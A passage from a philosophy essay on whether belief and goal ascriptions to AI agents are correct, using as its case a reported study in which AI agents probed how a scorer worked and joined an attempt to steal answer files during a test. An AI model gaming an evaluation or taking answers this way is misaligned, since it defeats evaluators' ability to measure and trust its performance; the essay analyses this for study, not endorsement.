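For a realist, the statement is correct if the agents had internal states that represented learning about the scorer and functioned as a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify such a state easily in Smallville, because the program makes plans from the goals in each character's file. The OpenAI agents' written reasoning is similar in that a model uses its earlier text as input when it continues. But a sentence about the scorer may accompany the plan without causing it. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence, or changing the activations behind it, and seeing whether the agent still joins the attack.

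A realist who derives content from history would also want to know what training rewarded. If training strengthened a state because the state led models to find out how graders work, that would support the ascription. If training strengthened the state only because it led to high scores, the goal might be better described as getting a high score. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour.

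An interpretationist would favour the scorer, because it would be irrational for an agent to take great risks to steal an answer it already has. Lewis's principle of charity also supports ascribing the false belief, which was reasonable on the agents' evidence because the paper they had read about the test led them to expect a check on their methods. The interpretation must also cover what the agents would have done in other circumstances, so the experiment in which we tell them how the scoring works would matter. An interpretationist would count a good result as part of what makes the ascription correct, whereas a realist would count it only as evidence.

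A deflationist such as Egan can accept more than one description. A journalist may say that the agents wanted to cheat, while the designers of the next test will find it more useful to hear that the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked. These descriptions don't conflict. But whether the agents wanted to steal answers or to study the scorer isn't just a matter of convenience, because agents with these two motives would respond differently to the same information. People who thought the agents were after solutions might protect the answer files better and leave the false belief about the scorer in place.

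### When a prediction works but no single state matches it

Suppose researchers later examine the agents' activations and find no stable state that corresponds to wanting to understand the scorer, but the ascription still predicts what the agents do. The ascription would still be useful, but whether it would also be correct depends on what the researchers find instead.

Researchers might find that different agents, or the same agent on different days, use different patterns of activation to the same effect. That wouldn't make the ascription false. Dennett's stockbroker doesn't have to place every order the same way to count as wanting the shares. The ascription is correct about the agent, and the only mistake would be to add that one particular component carries the goal.

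On the other hand, they might find a collection of separate habits that happened to agree in the situations people had looked at. The edited GPT-J may be like this. "It believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" correctly predicts its travel advice but not what it writes about towers in Rome. In such a case the ascription is useful over a limited range, and correct only to a degree. Some philosophers already accept degrees of belief in this sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Eric Schwitzgebel's view that something with only some of the dispositions that go with a belief is a borderline case of a believer. (He counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among them, but the idea of a borderline case doesn't depend on that.)

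A strict realist will object that this is too generous even in the first case, and that an ascription without a matching state is a convenient falsehood, like the navigator's sphere of stars. The objection has some force, because if successful prediction were enough, Block's giant table of conversations would count as a thinker. But we can exclude the table, as before, by requiring a belief or goal to have common causes that affect many actions, and those causes needn't form a single distinct state. Wijk and colleagues' evidence can't show whether the Hugging Face agents met this requirement, because it consists of what the agents wrote and did, not their activations.
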